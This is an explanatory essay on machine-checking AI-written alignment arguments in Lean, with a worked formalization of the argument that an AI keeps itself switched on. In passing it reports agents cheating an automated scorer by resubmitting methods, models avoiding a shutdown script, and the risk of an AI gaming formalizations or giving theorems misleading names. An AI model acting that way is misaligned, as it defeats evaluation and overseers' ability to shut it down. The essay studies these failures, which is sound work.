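# Formal argument checking as a verifier for conceptual alignment research written by AI

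## Conceptual alignment research and the proposal to check it by machine

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Some researchers train a model to deceive less and measure the result, some trace the computations inside a model, and some reason about how systems more capable than today's might go wrong and what could prevent it. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, and people have to decide which results to rely on when they build and release the next system. Other researchers can repeat an experiment, but they can check an argument only by reading it and thinking about whether it holds. One proposal is to accept such arguments from an AI system only if they are written in a formal language, so that a program can check every step.

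### What AI systems already do

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike (2026) reported that over the course of 2025, Anthropic's Claude models came to write almost all of the company's research code, run standard training and evaluation jobs mostly on their own, and do most of the reading of model transcripts.

AI agents later carried out whole studies. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. Researchers score a method by the share of the performance gap it recovers between the weak teacher and the strong model at its best. According to Anthropic, two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, and the agents recovered 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

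In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner went on to study ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (giving up a true answer to agree with the user) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score on these benchmarks. For all ten failures, the top method also improved on the untrained model on a further benchmark hidden from the agents.

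Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to each spend up to eight hours on an idea of their own. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all of them. The comparison favors the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 noisy attempts. Monitoring detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score.

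The agents could make 150 attempts at a failure because an automatic evaluation scored each one. There is no benchmark for essays on why a training scheme would fail in systems that do not exist yet. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claim to tasks that benchmarks or automated audits can measure, and say the results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise.

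### Sorting research by how people evaluate it

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith divides research more finely, into three kinds. In the first, which he calls "number go up", evaluators check whether a well-defined metric improved. A standard example is a model's error in predicting internet text. Much of the work on making AI more capable is of this kind, and so is some alignment work, including efforts to lower a model's measured rate of sycophancy.

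His second kind is normal science, which asks looser questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data, what it predicts, and whether the mathematics is right. Experts still tend to converge on answers. Carlsmith credits this to the constant contact of ideas with experiment and to what he calls formal evaluation methods, the methods of mathematics and logic, which include proof checking by people as well as by computer. Most experimental work on alignment belongs here. One of his examples is the 2025 finding by Betley and colleagues that language models trained on insecure code become misaligned in other ways.

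Conceptual research, the third kind, has neither support. People think about a question, argue, and come to a view, but they never find out whether they were right, or they find out too late for it to matter. Carlsmith's standard example is philosophy, and he also includes futurism and some political debate.

Whether a piece of work counts as conceptual research depends on the tools available for judging it, not on the kind of thinking that went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but physicists could test it by prediction and by mathematics, so Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research. The classification can also change over time. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed AI safety via debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Readers could then assess the proposal only by thinking it through,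 but researchers have since run experiments on it. Conceptual alignment research is therefore alignment work that neither experiment nor established formal methods can test when people must judge it. Besides the debate proposal, Carlsmith lists Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, which gave an early version of the case for worrying about alignment, and the 2021 agenda from Christiano and colleagues for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to report what it knows even where people cannot check the answer.

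Carlsmith thinks humans have a weak record at evaluating this third kind. He grants that thinking yields some signal and that philosophy has made progress, but disagreement in such fields is wide and persistent. As an example from alignment, he quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, who complained that people had argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, two honest humans, without settling it. Readers of a colleague's paper also usually know that the colleague was trying to get the matter right. They may have no such assurance about an AI system, which could have learned to write what its evaluators like to read.

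How much this matters depends on how much conceptual work the field needs, and researchers disagree about that. Carlsmith expects a safe path to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to require threat models, strategies and safety cases that no experiment can settle in advance. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic, though, that developers could build an AI system equal to the best human alignment researchers mainly through extensive experiments, without major conceptual advances.

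*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, gives a second classification that cuts across his. It places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction taken from Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result, have clear criteria of success on which experts reliably agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may differ over the output. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as telling whether a photograph shows a bus, which most people can do though few could write down the rule they use. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those the paper calls hard to supervise, where human judgment is systematically wrong.

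Fuzzy tasks also arise outside conceptual research. A researcher who has run a clean experiment on one model's honesty still has to judge what the result implies about a different model in deployment. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment requires unusually many such judgments because researchers cannot observe whether a deployed system would do serious harm and must reason from proxies. Physicists have also made fuzzy judgments that proved wrong. They believed for decades in an ether that carried light waves, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 led them to give it up. In alignment, researchers could discover such a mistake by releasing a dangerous system.

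Leike is more hopeful, though he too classes automated alignment research as a "hard fuzzy task" and concedes that his team made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite months of trying. He expects people to be able to read and understand the work of a human-level AI researcher, since it falls within their own expertise. The ten-year dispute that Yudkowsky describes is evidence against relying on this too heavily, at least for conceptual work, and Bowkis and colleagues add that errors in AI-written research may be harder to spot than errors in human research. Leike also proposes making progress measurable wherever possible, so that fuzzy tasks can be scored numerically. Machine checking would instead try to restate the work as a proof.

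### The terms of logic and of proof software

An argument consists of statements, called premises, and a conclusion they are meant to support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* calls an argument valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. It gives this example: all toasters are made of gold; all things made of gold are time-travel devices; therefore all toasters are time-travel devices. The argument is valid because anyone who accepted both premises would have to accept the conclusion, but it is unsound because the premises are false.

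Validity depends on form alone. Any argument of the form "all A are B, all B are C, therefore all A are C" is valid, whatever A, B and C stand for. An argument can be shown to be invalid by describing a situation, called a countermodel, in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. The actual world is a countermodel to the argument "all basketballs are round, the Earth is round, therefore the Earth is a basketball". A failed argument can still have a true conclusion, so refuting an argument that a system is safe does not show that the system is dangerous.

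Everyday language often hides the form of a statement. "The King and Queen are visiting dignitaries" may mean that they are guests or that they are calling on some, and different things follow from each reading. Logicians therefore write arguments in artificial languages where each expression has one form. To write an argument's premises, definitions and conclusion in such a language is to formalize it, and the resulting text is a formalization. The toaster argument comes out like this, where the symbol ∀x means "for every thing x" and the arrow means "if … then":

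- Premise 1: ∀x (Toaster(x) → Gold(x))
- Premise 2: ∀x (Gold(x) → TimeTravel(x))
- Conclusion: ∀x (Toaster(x) → TimeTravel(x))

A proof assistant is software that people or AI systems use to write proofs in a formal language and check them. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq are the best known. A small program inside the proof assistant, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. Lean's developers describe theirs as a minimal kernel that "does nothing other than check proof terms", which are proofs written out in full. Lean also contains a lot of code that helps find proofs. The kernel must still check any proof this code finds, so a bug in that code should not let an invalid proof through.

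The kernel would accept the toaster argument. It has no information about toasters and needs none. The premises enter the formal text either as hypotheses of the theorem or as axioms, statements that the text assumes without proof, and the kernel tests only whether the conclusion follows from them. Lean's documentation is plain on the point: a theorem that uses an axiom of the author's own holds only relative to that axiom. It also separates the question whether a theorem has a valid proof from the question what the theorem means. (Logicians and programmers have a second use for "sound", for a whole system of logic that proves nothing it should not. A proof assistant can be sound in that sense while it certifies an unsound argument about toasters.)

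Autoformalization is formalization by an AI system or other computer program. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 81 papers, traces the term to work on mathematics in 2018 and shows that researchers also pursue the same task in logical inference, planning and knowledge representation, often without using the word. Under its definition, the formal text must be equivalent in meaning to the original by some stated criterion. A formalization is faithful if it keeps the original's meaning, with nothing added, dropped or changed. Mensfelt and colleagues distinguish this ideal from the tests a computer can run in its place, which only approximate it.

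One reason for the gap is that formal symbols carry no meaning of their own. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that nothing in the formula Cube(A) makes it a statement about cubes. "Cube" could equally stand for "room", and renaming it P₁ would not change the formula's logic. The name gives human readers a hint, but a separate list in ordinary language defines what each symbol stands for.

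### The proposal

Under the proposal, developers would accept a piece of AI-written conceptual alignment research only if its argument has been formalized and the kernel of a proof assistant has accepted the proof. An AI system could first write the argument in prose, and the same system or another could then formalize it. Developers would send back any work whose proof the kernel rejects. Once the kernel accepts a proof, people would examine the premises, the definitions and the conclusion.

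One advantage of the check is that it does not depend on the author. Carlsmith observes that most evaluation implicitly relies on knowing where a piece of work came from. A detective, for example, believes a detailed alibi partly because few suspects could invent one so consistent. He offers factoring as a rare exception, because anyone can multiply the claimed prime factors of a large number and see whether the product is right, however clever or dishonest the source. With a correct kernel, anyone can check the step from premises to conclusion in the same way.

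*Asking the Right Question* (Miranda, 2026) makes the fullest case for this division of labor. The essay, by a researcher at Stanford, is about complex AI-generated arguments in general, not alignment specifically. Miranda's colleagues complain that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it, trust it and end up confident of results they cannot explain. Miranda answers that checking has a structure readers can exploit. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. The proof runs to hundreds of pages, and few people could audit it. If the theorem and its proof are written in Lean, the kernel checks the proof, and a person has to confirm only that the short formal statement expresses the theorem. Miranda does not call that easy, and regards a valid proof of the wrong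 statement as "worse than no proof at all". But confirming the statement takes far less work than reading the proof.

Miranda expects the method to apply widely. If mathematics can express most of what people care about, many problems of supervising AI reduce to asking the right question, and Miranda includes even love among the things that a sufficiently rich formal language could describe. The essay gives no worked example of that kind, and its evidence comes from mathematics and software. In an addendum on an OpenAI model's May 2026 disproof of a conjecture in discrete geometry, Miranda argues that informal expert review will not keep pace as such arguments become more common.

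Fermat's Last Theorem is unusually well suited to machine checking. Its statement takes one line, its proof is enormous, and the proof can rest on the standard axioms of mathematics, which almost no reader will dispute. An argument that some training method yields honest models needs its own premises about training, models, and what honesty is, and the reasoning from them to the conclusion may take only half a dozen steps. People would still have to read most of the argument even if a machine checked the reasoning. Machine checking saves the most labor when a long chain of inference starts from a few premises. Some conceptual work looks like this, such as proofs that no method of a certain kind can succeed, but how much of the field does is an open question.

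Checking an argument about AI is also different from verifying an AI system. Engineers have long used proof assistants to prove facts about how software behaves; Miranda mentions that Amazon's cloud division uses Lean to verify Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Some safety researchers want similar guarantees for AI, and Brunello and colleagues cite Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) for the view that formal guarantees are essential. Such a guarantee would concern a particular system, establishing, for instance, that its actions stay within stated limits.

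A check on an argument instead tests whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Suppose an AI system writes that training method M makes any model honest about its own uncertainty, that the developers trained model S with method M, and that S is therefore honest about its uncertainty. The kernel will accept this argument without examining S's code, its internal parameters or anything S has written. If the claim about method M is false, S may mislead its users even though the proof is correct.

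Carlsmith defines conceptual research as work that formal methods cannot evaluate, so the proposal to check it with a proof assistant looks paradoxical. In a footnote, he writes that AI systems may one day produce theorems relevant to alignment for a theorem prover to check, and that he would not count this work as conceptual. The proposal is therefore a way to move work out of the conceptual class, much as experiments moved the debate proposal out of it once suitable models existed.

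The move is only partial, because Carlsmith also holds that whether a formalization is adequate remains a conceptual question. His list of conceptual work includes two attempts to define agency mathematically, by Kenton and colleagues in 2022 and by Garrabrant and colleagues in 2021. He counts them as conceptual even though they are already formal, because much of the value of such work lies in the claim that the mathematics captures an idea people had before, and no formal method evaluates that claim. Even if a proof assistant confirmed every theorem that follows from one of these definitions, readers would still have to decide whether the definition captures agency.

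## How an alignment argument is written out for a proof checker

People who doubt that a malfunctioning AI system could do lasting harm often say that its operators could switch it off. A common reply is that the system would have a reason to stop them. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine whose objective is to fetch coffee will fail if someone switches it off on the way, so disabling the off-switch helps it succeed. In one sentence, the argument is: "An AI with a goal cannot achieve it when switched off, so it will keep itself on."

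Thorstad (2026) states the argument more carefully in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, in three steps. For a wide range of goals and situations, agents improve their chances of achieving the goal by preserving themselves. Agents with such goals are therefore likely to try to preserve themselves, and so they are likely to avoid shutdown. The one-sentence version leaves out "a wide range" and "likely" and makes a claim about every AI system that has a goal. It is cruder, but short enough to follow from English to a checked proof.

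### From English to symbols

The first step in writing a formal text is to choose predicates, which are expressions such as HasGoal(x) that become true or false once x stands for a particular thing. This argument requires four predicates.

| Predicate | Intended reading |
|---|---|
| HasGoal(x) | x has a goal |
| PrefersOn(x) | x prefers staying on to being off |
| CanAct(x) | x is able to stop people from switching it off |
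| StaysOn(x) | x stays on |

With these predicates, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

- P1: ∀x (HasGoal(x) → PrefersOn(x)). Every system with a goal prefers to stay on.
- P2: ∀x (PrefersOn(x) ∧ CanAct(x) → StaysOn(x)). Every system that prefers to stay on, and is able to, stays on. The symbol ∧ means "and".
- C: ∀x (HasGoal(x) → StaysOn(x)). Every system with a goal stays on.

Neither preference nor ability appears in the English sentence. The first half of the sentence is about a system failing to achieve its goal, which becomes a claim in P1 about what the system prefers. CanAct appears in P2 because a preference alone does not keep a system running. Another author might have chosen differently, since one passage can have several formalizations that differ in structure or level of abstraction, as Mensfelt and colleagues note. AI systems also make plain mistakes at this stage,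 but we can assume for now that the three lines are a fair rendering.

In Lean, they look like this:

```lean
variable {System : Type} {HasGoal PrefersOn CanAct StaysOn : System → Prop}

theorem attempt
    (P1 : ∀ x, HasGoal x → PrefersOn x)
    (P2 : ∀ x, PrefersOn x ∧ CanAct x → StaysOn x) :
    ∀ x, HasGoal x → StaysOn x :=
  fun x h => P2 x ⟨P1 x h, sorry⟩
```

The first line introduces a collection called `System` and four predicates on it. `Prop` is Lean's type of statements. According to the chapter *Quantifiers and Equality* in the official tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, a predicate on a type `α` is an object of type `α → Prop`. `HasGoal` therefore takes a system and returns the statement that the system has a goal. The premises are in parentheses, as hypotheses of the theorem. The conclusion follows the colon, and the proof follows `:=`.

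### Where the proof breaks

To prove C, the author must take an arbitrary system x, assume that it has a goal (h in the code), and show that it stays on. Only P2 leads to StaysOn, and it requires that x prefers to stay on and is able to. P1 and h together establish the preference, but nothing in the argument establishes the ability. If the author leaves a blank there, Lean stops with an error and displays the missing statement, CanAct x.

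The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean then compiles the file with a warning and records that the theorem depends on an axiom named `sorryAx`. According to the *Axioms* chapter of Lean's language manual, that axiom can prove anything, and finished proofs should not contain it.

A countermodel shows that the argument is invalid, whereas a failed proof attempt may only mean that the author missed a proof. In one countermodel, the only AI system is a chess program that has the goal of winning its game and prefers to stay on, but cannot affect its power supply. Its operator switches it off. P1 holds because the only system with a goal prefers to stay on. P2 holds because it covers only systems that can keep themselves on, and there are none. C fails because the program has a goal but is off.

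In a world with one system, each of the four predicates is either true or false of it, which gives sixteen possible descriptions, exactly one of which is a countermodel. For C to fail, HasGoal must be true and StaysOn false. P1 then makes PrefersOn true, and P2 makes CanAct false. Larger worlds also have countermodels, each containing at least one system that fits this description. The countermodel therefore shows the same gap that stopped the proof.

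Lean can check the countermodel itself:

```lean
theorem countermodel :
    ∃ HasGoal PrefersOn CanAct StaysOn : Unit → Prop,
      (∀ x, HasGoal x → PrefersOn x) ∧
      (∀ x, PrefersOn x ∧ CanAct x → StaysOn x) ∧
      ¬ ∀ x, HasGoal x → StaysOn x :=
  ⟨fun _ => True, fun _ => True, fun _ => False, fun _ => False,
    fun _ _ => trivial, fun _ p => p.2, fun c => c () trivial⟩
```

Unit is a type with exactly one member, which represents the chess program. The symbol ∃ means "there exists" and ¬ means "not". The first line of the proof gives the four truth values in order, and the second line shows that both premises hold and the conclusion fails.

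Nakamura (2026), in *Bennett's Conjecture in Lean 4*, applied the same method to a forty-year dispute over whether an argument in Spinoza's *Ethics* is valid. Lean's language has no way to state that a conclusion cannot be proved from certain premises, so Nakamura argues this step briefly outside Lean. A proof of the conclusion from the premises would apply to every world where the premises hold, including the countermodel. But the conclusion is false in the countermodel, so no such proof exists, provided that Lean's logic is consistent.

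### Two repairs that make different claims

One way to close the gap is to add the missing assumption as a third premise, P3: every system with a goal is able to stop people from switching it off. Another is to leave the premises alone and claim less, concluding only that every system that has a goal *and* is able to keep itself on stays on. Both versions compile:

```lean
theorem added_premise
    (P1 : ∀ x, HasGoal x → PrefersOn x)
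    (P2 : ∀ x, PrefersOn x ∧ CanAct x → StaysOn x)
    (P3 : ∀ x, HasGoal x → CanAct x) :
    ∀ x, HasGoal x → StaysOn x :=
  fun x h => P2 x ⟨P1 x h, P3 x h⟩

theorem narrowed_conclusion
    (P1 : ∀ x, HasGoal x → PrefersOn x)
    (P2 : ∀ x, PrefersOn x ∧ CanAct x → StaysOn x) :
    ∀ x, HasGoal x ∧ CanAct x → StaysOn x :=
  fun x h => P2 x ⟨P1 x h.1, h.2⟩
```

The kernel accepts both versions, and their proofs differ by only a few characters. But P3 covers every system with a goal, so the chess program alone makes it false. The argument with P3 is therefore unsound and doesn't support any conclusion, even about systems that could resist their operators. The chess program is not a counterexample to the narrowed version, which makes no claim about systems that cannot affect their switch.

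The two versions also have different implications for developers. A developer who accepts P1, P2 and P3 must expect every goal-directed system to keep itself on, and can avoid the problem only by not building such systems. Without P3, it might also be possible to avoid the problem by building systems that cannot interfere with their own shutdown, though the theorem does not show that this would work. The broad conclusion follows from the narrowed one together with P3, so anyone who wants to keep it must defend P3 separately.

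Authors face the same choice in serious work. Spinoza claimed that two substances cannot share any attribute. Nakamura added a premise that one modern defender of Spinoza relies on, that distinct substances must differ in at least one attribute. With it, Lean accepted a six-line proof of a narrower claim, that two substances sharing *all* their attributes are identical. A counterexample with four things showed that Spinoza's full claim still did not follow. In a second case, Nakamura obtained the full conclusion by adding premises, but one was about as strong as the statement it was supposed to support, a result Nakamura describes as "relocation, not elimination, of the commitment".

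Thorstad worked through the shutdown argument by hand and found a related problem with its conclusion. To support worries about human extinction, the conclusion would have to apply to situations where the system's actions would cause a catastrophe. But a catastrophe would set back many of the goals a system might have, so a system with such goals might prefer to be shut down. The revised conclusion therefore needs stronger premises, for example that the system places no final value on human welfare. A prover would not have detected this problem, because the original three steps do not include catastrophe.

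### Reading Lean's output

The Lean command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a theorem relies on, directly or through other theorems. It lists none for either repaired theorem. The argument still has premises, but they are in each theorem's statement rather than declared as axioms.

In the Zulip Chat Archive (2022), a record of the Lean community's discussions, Lean user Yakov Pechersky proved a theorem with the hypothesis that 1 = 2 and the conclusion that 3 = 4. Lean accepted the proof and listed no axioms. When he instead proved 3 = 4 from a separate statement that 1 = 2, whose own proof was only a `sorry`, Lean listed the `sorry` as an axiom.

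The author could also declare P1, P2 and P3 as axioms, along with System and the four predicates. The same command would then list all eight names. This wouldn't make the argument better or worse, but it would change where reviewers must look for its assumptions. Careful reviewers check both the statement and the axioms, since an author may split the assumptions between them.

When the premises are written as hypotheses, the result is a conditional theorem, which proves that the conclusion holds if the premises do. Anyone who uses such a theorem has to supply a proof of the hypothesis, as Ruben Van de Velde explained in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025). A mathematician can often do that, but nobody can prove in Lean that real AI systems with goals prefer to stay on (P1). Anyone who applies the theorem to a real system must therefore support P1 with experiments, observation or further argument.

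### What the kernel does not notice

P1 is false of some possible systems. Russell wrote that self-preservation follows from "more or less *any*" definite objective, but Conitzer's paper describes an exception, an AI system whose primary goal is to be turned off. Its developers would give it useful work as a secondary goal and make the off-switch hard to reach. A weak system would do the work because it couldn't reach the switch, while a system strong enough to be dangerous would switch itself off. Conitzer acknowledges the difficulties, including the risk that such a system might switch itself off in some destructive way. But the system only has to be possible to be a counterexample to P1, because it has a goal and does not prefer to stay on.

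If developers built this system tomorrow, both repaired theorems would still compile, just as the toaster argument would.

The kernel also doesn't use the meanings of the predicates. If we rename HasGoal to Teapot, PrefersOn to Heavy, CanAct to French and StaysOn to Asleep, the narrowed theorem becomes "if every teapot is heavy, and everything heavy and French is asleep, then every French teapot is asleep." The proof after `:=` works unchanged, because the first line of the file introduces the four predicates as variables. The theorem is about *any* four predicates on *any* type of thing, and the version about AI is one instance.

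A proof checker does not test whether a theorem's name matches its statement. Nakamura's first draft contained a theorem named as if it showed that a certain axiom could not be derived from a certain principle, but its statement was just True, which is trivial to prove. Nakamura replaced it with countermodels because a reader skimming the file could have thought the claim in the name had been machine-checked. An AI system that writes its own theorem names could create the same false impression, accidentally or deliberately.

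Evidence against a valid argument's conclusion is also evidence against its premises. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. GPT-5 was one of three models that avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of cases, so it evidently could do so. When a prompt told the models to comply with shutdown, GPT-5's rate fell to zero. If a list of problems to solve counts as a goal, GPT-5 had a goal and could have kept itself on but did not, so the narrowed conclusion is false for GPT-5. Because the proof is correct, P1 or P2 must then be false as well, but the kernel's check does not show which.

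### Which tool does which step

*Autoformalizing Natural Language to First-Order Logic* (2024), by Lalwani, Kim and colleagues, describes a program that carries out almost the whole sequence on ordinary English. A language model splits a passage into a claim and what the writer infers from it, picks out the things and properties involved, and assembles a formula. A solver, which is a program that searches for values satisfying a formula, then looks for a situation where the inference fails. If it finds one, the language model explains it in English. In one test passage, the writer had met a tall man who loved cheese and concluded that all tall people like it. The program's counterexample was John, who is tall and likes cheese, and Jane, who is tall and need not like it.

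The program also adds background knowledge, much as the author of the switch-off argument might add P3. In another test passage, a boy jumps on a skateboard, and the writer infers that he is doing a skateboarding trick. This follows only if jumping on the skateboard counts as doing a trick, so the program adds that premise. A human reader would probably grant it. But the same step could make a bad alignment argument valid by adding the assumption it lacked, so reviewers need to know which premises were in the original text and which the program added.

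Lalwani and colleagues tested the program with the 2024 model GPT-4o on a set made up half of valid inferences and half of fallacies, mostly from quiz websites. The program classified 78% correctly, while GPT-4o on its own classified 96% correctly. When the fallacies came from news articles on climate change, the program classified 80% correctly, compared with 70% for GPT-4o on its own. When a solver returns an answer, that answer is correct for the formula it received, so most of the program's errors probably arose in the translation and the added premises.

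Other programs specialize in finding countermodels, such as the one Blanchette and Nipkow introduced for Isabelle in *Nitpick* (2009). Given axioms A and a proposed theorem P, it searches for a finite world where A is true and P is false, trying worlds of different sizes in turn. If a finite countermodel exists, the program will find it unless it runs out of memory. Blanchette and Nipkow remark that most "theorems" are false when people first enter them into a proof assistant, typically because of a typing error or a missing assumption. The switch-off argument is missing an assumption, the claim about ability.

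*Picking Nits* (Blanchette 2025), the Nitpick manual, takes a small lemma through the same cycle of failure and repair. Nitpick finds a countermodel with three elements. Blanchette adds the condition that exactly one thing of the relevant kind exists, after which Nitpick finds no countermodel, even in worlds of up to fifty elements. Sledgehammer, an automated prover, then produces a one-line proof. The proof is needed because a claim can be false even when Nitpick finds no countermodel. In another of the manual's examples, Nitpick fails to refute the claim that an arbitrary property holds of the function that adds one to a number. The claim is plainly not a theorem, but Nitpick searches finite worlds and there are infinitely many numbers.

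Lean has lacked an equally good tool. In *Model finding/Automatic counter example generation in Lean*, Bayer (2024) asked other users for one, and the developer Henrik Böving replied that SlimCheck, which tests statements on random examples, was the only tool dedicated to the task. Language models can now find some counterexamples. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) trained models to propose a counterexample to a false mathematical statement and then write a Lean proof that it is one. Lean's kernel checks that proof and will reject it if the counterexample is wrong.

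Trying to prove a false statement can also reveal that it is false, but more slowly, and AI agents can miss the signs. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize part of statistical learning theory, the agents missed three false statements through several rounds of their own review. They kept leaving gaps marked with `sorry` and proposing increasingly drastic rewrites of the code, until a person constructed counterexamples by hand. *AI4SLT* recommends rereading the statement itself whenever a proof keeps failing.

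Lean users call the text after `:=` in the switch-off file a proof term. *Canonical for Automated Theorem Proving in Lean* (Norman and Avigad, 2025) presents a prover that searches for such terms automatically. A language model can also write them.

*Proofs Without Nominals* (2026), a study of Gödel's ontological argument for the existence of God, combines most of these tools. The author wrote the Lean version and parts of the Isabelle version while working continuously with Anthropic's Claude. Nitpick supplied the countermodels, and both proof assistants checked every theorem. The author then checked and revised every claim and takes responsibility for the content.

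### What a reviewer still has to read

*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) describes a program that picks out the parts of a large Lean project that people still have to read. The program starts from a chosen theorem and keeps every definition that its statement mentions, then every definition those depend on, and so on, along with all axioms. It drops anything that only a proof uses, because the kernel has already checked the proofs. It treats Lean's standard library and main mathematical library as trusted.

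For one theorem about Brownian motion, the program cut the number of items to review from 227 to 14. On average, it removed 94% to 99% of the items in three mathematical projects that consist mostly of proofs, but only 27% in a cryptography project that consists mostly of definitions. Yanahama and Sannai counted items but did not measure review time. Alignment arguments often have short proofs, so they probably resemble the cryptography project more. In the switch-off file, a reviewer can skip only the last line of each theorem.

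The reviewer must also read the table of predicates, which is not in the Lean file. An author could move some of the predicates' meaning into Lean, for instance by defining PrefersOn as assigning a higher value to staying on than to being off. Lean would then use the definition in its proofs, and the reviewer would have to judge it as well.

If the kernel is correct, an accepted proof guarantees that the conclusion is true whenever all the listed premises are true. This holds whatever the predicates mean, as long as each keeps one meaning throughout. No step in the proof relies on an unlisted assumption, so someone who rejects the conclusion must reject a particular premise or the translation.

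A written list of assumptions helps in this way even without a computer. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. Thornley proved from six stated assumptions that such an agent will reliably prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects with the button pressed. Thorstad leaves five assumptions unchallenged. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about whether it has interfered, and Thorstad points out that some natural responses to the theorem involve denying this.

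A step of reasoning can still hide *inside* a premise. P1 goes directly from having a goal to preferring to stay on, although the English argument passes through the claim that a system cannot achieve its goal when off. A more detailed formalization would add a predicate, FailsIfOff, for systems with a goal that would fail if they were off, and replace P1 with two premises:

- P1a: ∀x (HasGoal(x) → FailsIfOff(x)).
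- P1b: ∀x (FailsIfOff(x) → PrefersOn(x)).

Conitzer's system, whose goal is to be off, is a counterexample to P1a because being off does not make that goal fail. Thorstad's main objection to the informal argument concerns P1b. A system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, and may prefer to be off even though one of its other goals would then fail. If P1 is a single premise, these look like the same objection. The kernel accepts the argument whether or not P1 is split, so the author can't learn from the check that P1 should be split.

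## Whether the formal text matches the original argument

The kernel never receives the English argument, so changing the English would not change its verdict. *AIPROVER* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) sets four requirements for translating a theorem and its proof into Lean. Lean must accept the text, the proof must have no gaps, the formal theorem must state the same thing as the original, and the formal proof must follow the original reasoning. Lean can certify the first two. Checking the other two means comparing formal text with prose, which requires a human judge or a judge model (an AI model that grades the work of others).

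A small error in formalization can change the meaning of a theorem. Yanahama and Sannai give the example of an AI system that formalizes "3/2 = 1.5" without specifying the type of number. Lean defaults to whole numbers, for which division discards the remainder, so the statement becomes 3/2 = 1, and Lean will accept a proof of it. When Anthropic formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026, mathematicians supplied the formal target statements, as Jana and colleagues note, but an AI system that formalizes its own alignment argument also writes the target statement.

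### Four kinds of error

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) sorts unfaithful formalizations into four categories. The table applies them to an argument with the premises "Every system that uses method M reports its own errors" and "S uses method M", and the conclusion "S reports its own errors".

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A statement changes its meaning | "Every system that reports its own errors uses method M" |
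| Fabrication | The formal text assumes something the original does not | "S reports its own errors" appears as an axiom |
| Omission | A premise, or a condition inside one, disappears | "Every system reports its own errors" |
| Contradiction | The axioms conflict with one another | "S uses method M" and "S does not use method M" |

A contradiction is especially harmful because every statement follows from it, including the one the author wanted. Other errors can make the proof fail, which reveals the problem. For example, the mistranslation in the table reverses the first premise, so the conclusion no longer follows. Kim and colleagues use the term "formalization gaming" only for errors that let a proof compile when a faithful version would not, whether or not the model intended them.

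One study tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, two models from 2025, on 303 short logic problems. Each problem gives some premises in English and a conclusion. The model had to write the premises as Lean axioms and then prove the conclusion, prove its negation, or report that it could do neither. It could revise its code after seeing compiler errors.

In the one-pass setting, the models wrote the axioms, the theorem and the proof together. Some prompts specified which answer to prove, and some also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. Kim and colleagues designed these prompts to elicit gaming but found no systematic gaming. Lean accepted 87% to 99% of the outputs, and models told to prove a wrong answer usually reported failure. When the models could choose their answer, they gave no definite one in 27% to 43% of cases, and 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct. A judge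 model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers and judged the formalization faithful in 95.

This evidence comes mostly from wrong or inconsistent answers, because those are the ones an automatic check can flag. It also depends on the judge model, which made mistakes. In one problem, the conclusion concerned "a design by Max", and DeepSeek-R1 translated it with the predicate Adores, as if Max admired the design instead of having made it. The judge model missed this error, even though DeepSeek-R1 had written out its interpretation in its reasoning trace, the text it produces before answering.

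### Separating translation from proof

One precaution is to finish the translation before attempting the proof. In the two-stage setting, the model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of a proof. A second call received this text and the English version, with an instruction to add the proof and change nothing else. The share of correct definite answers fell to between 70% and 91%.

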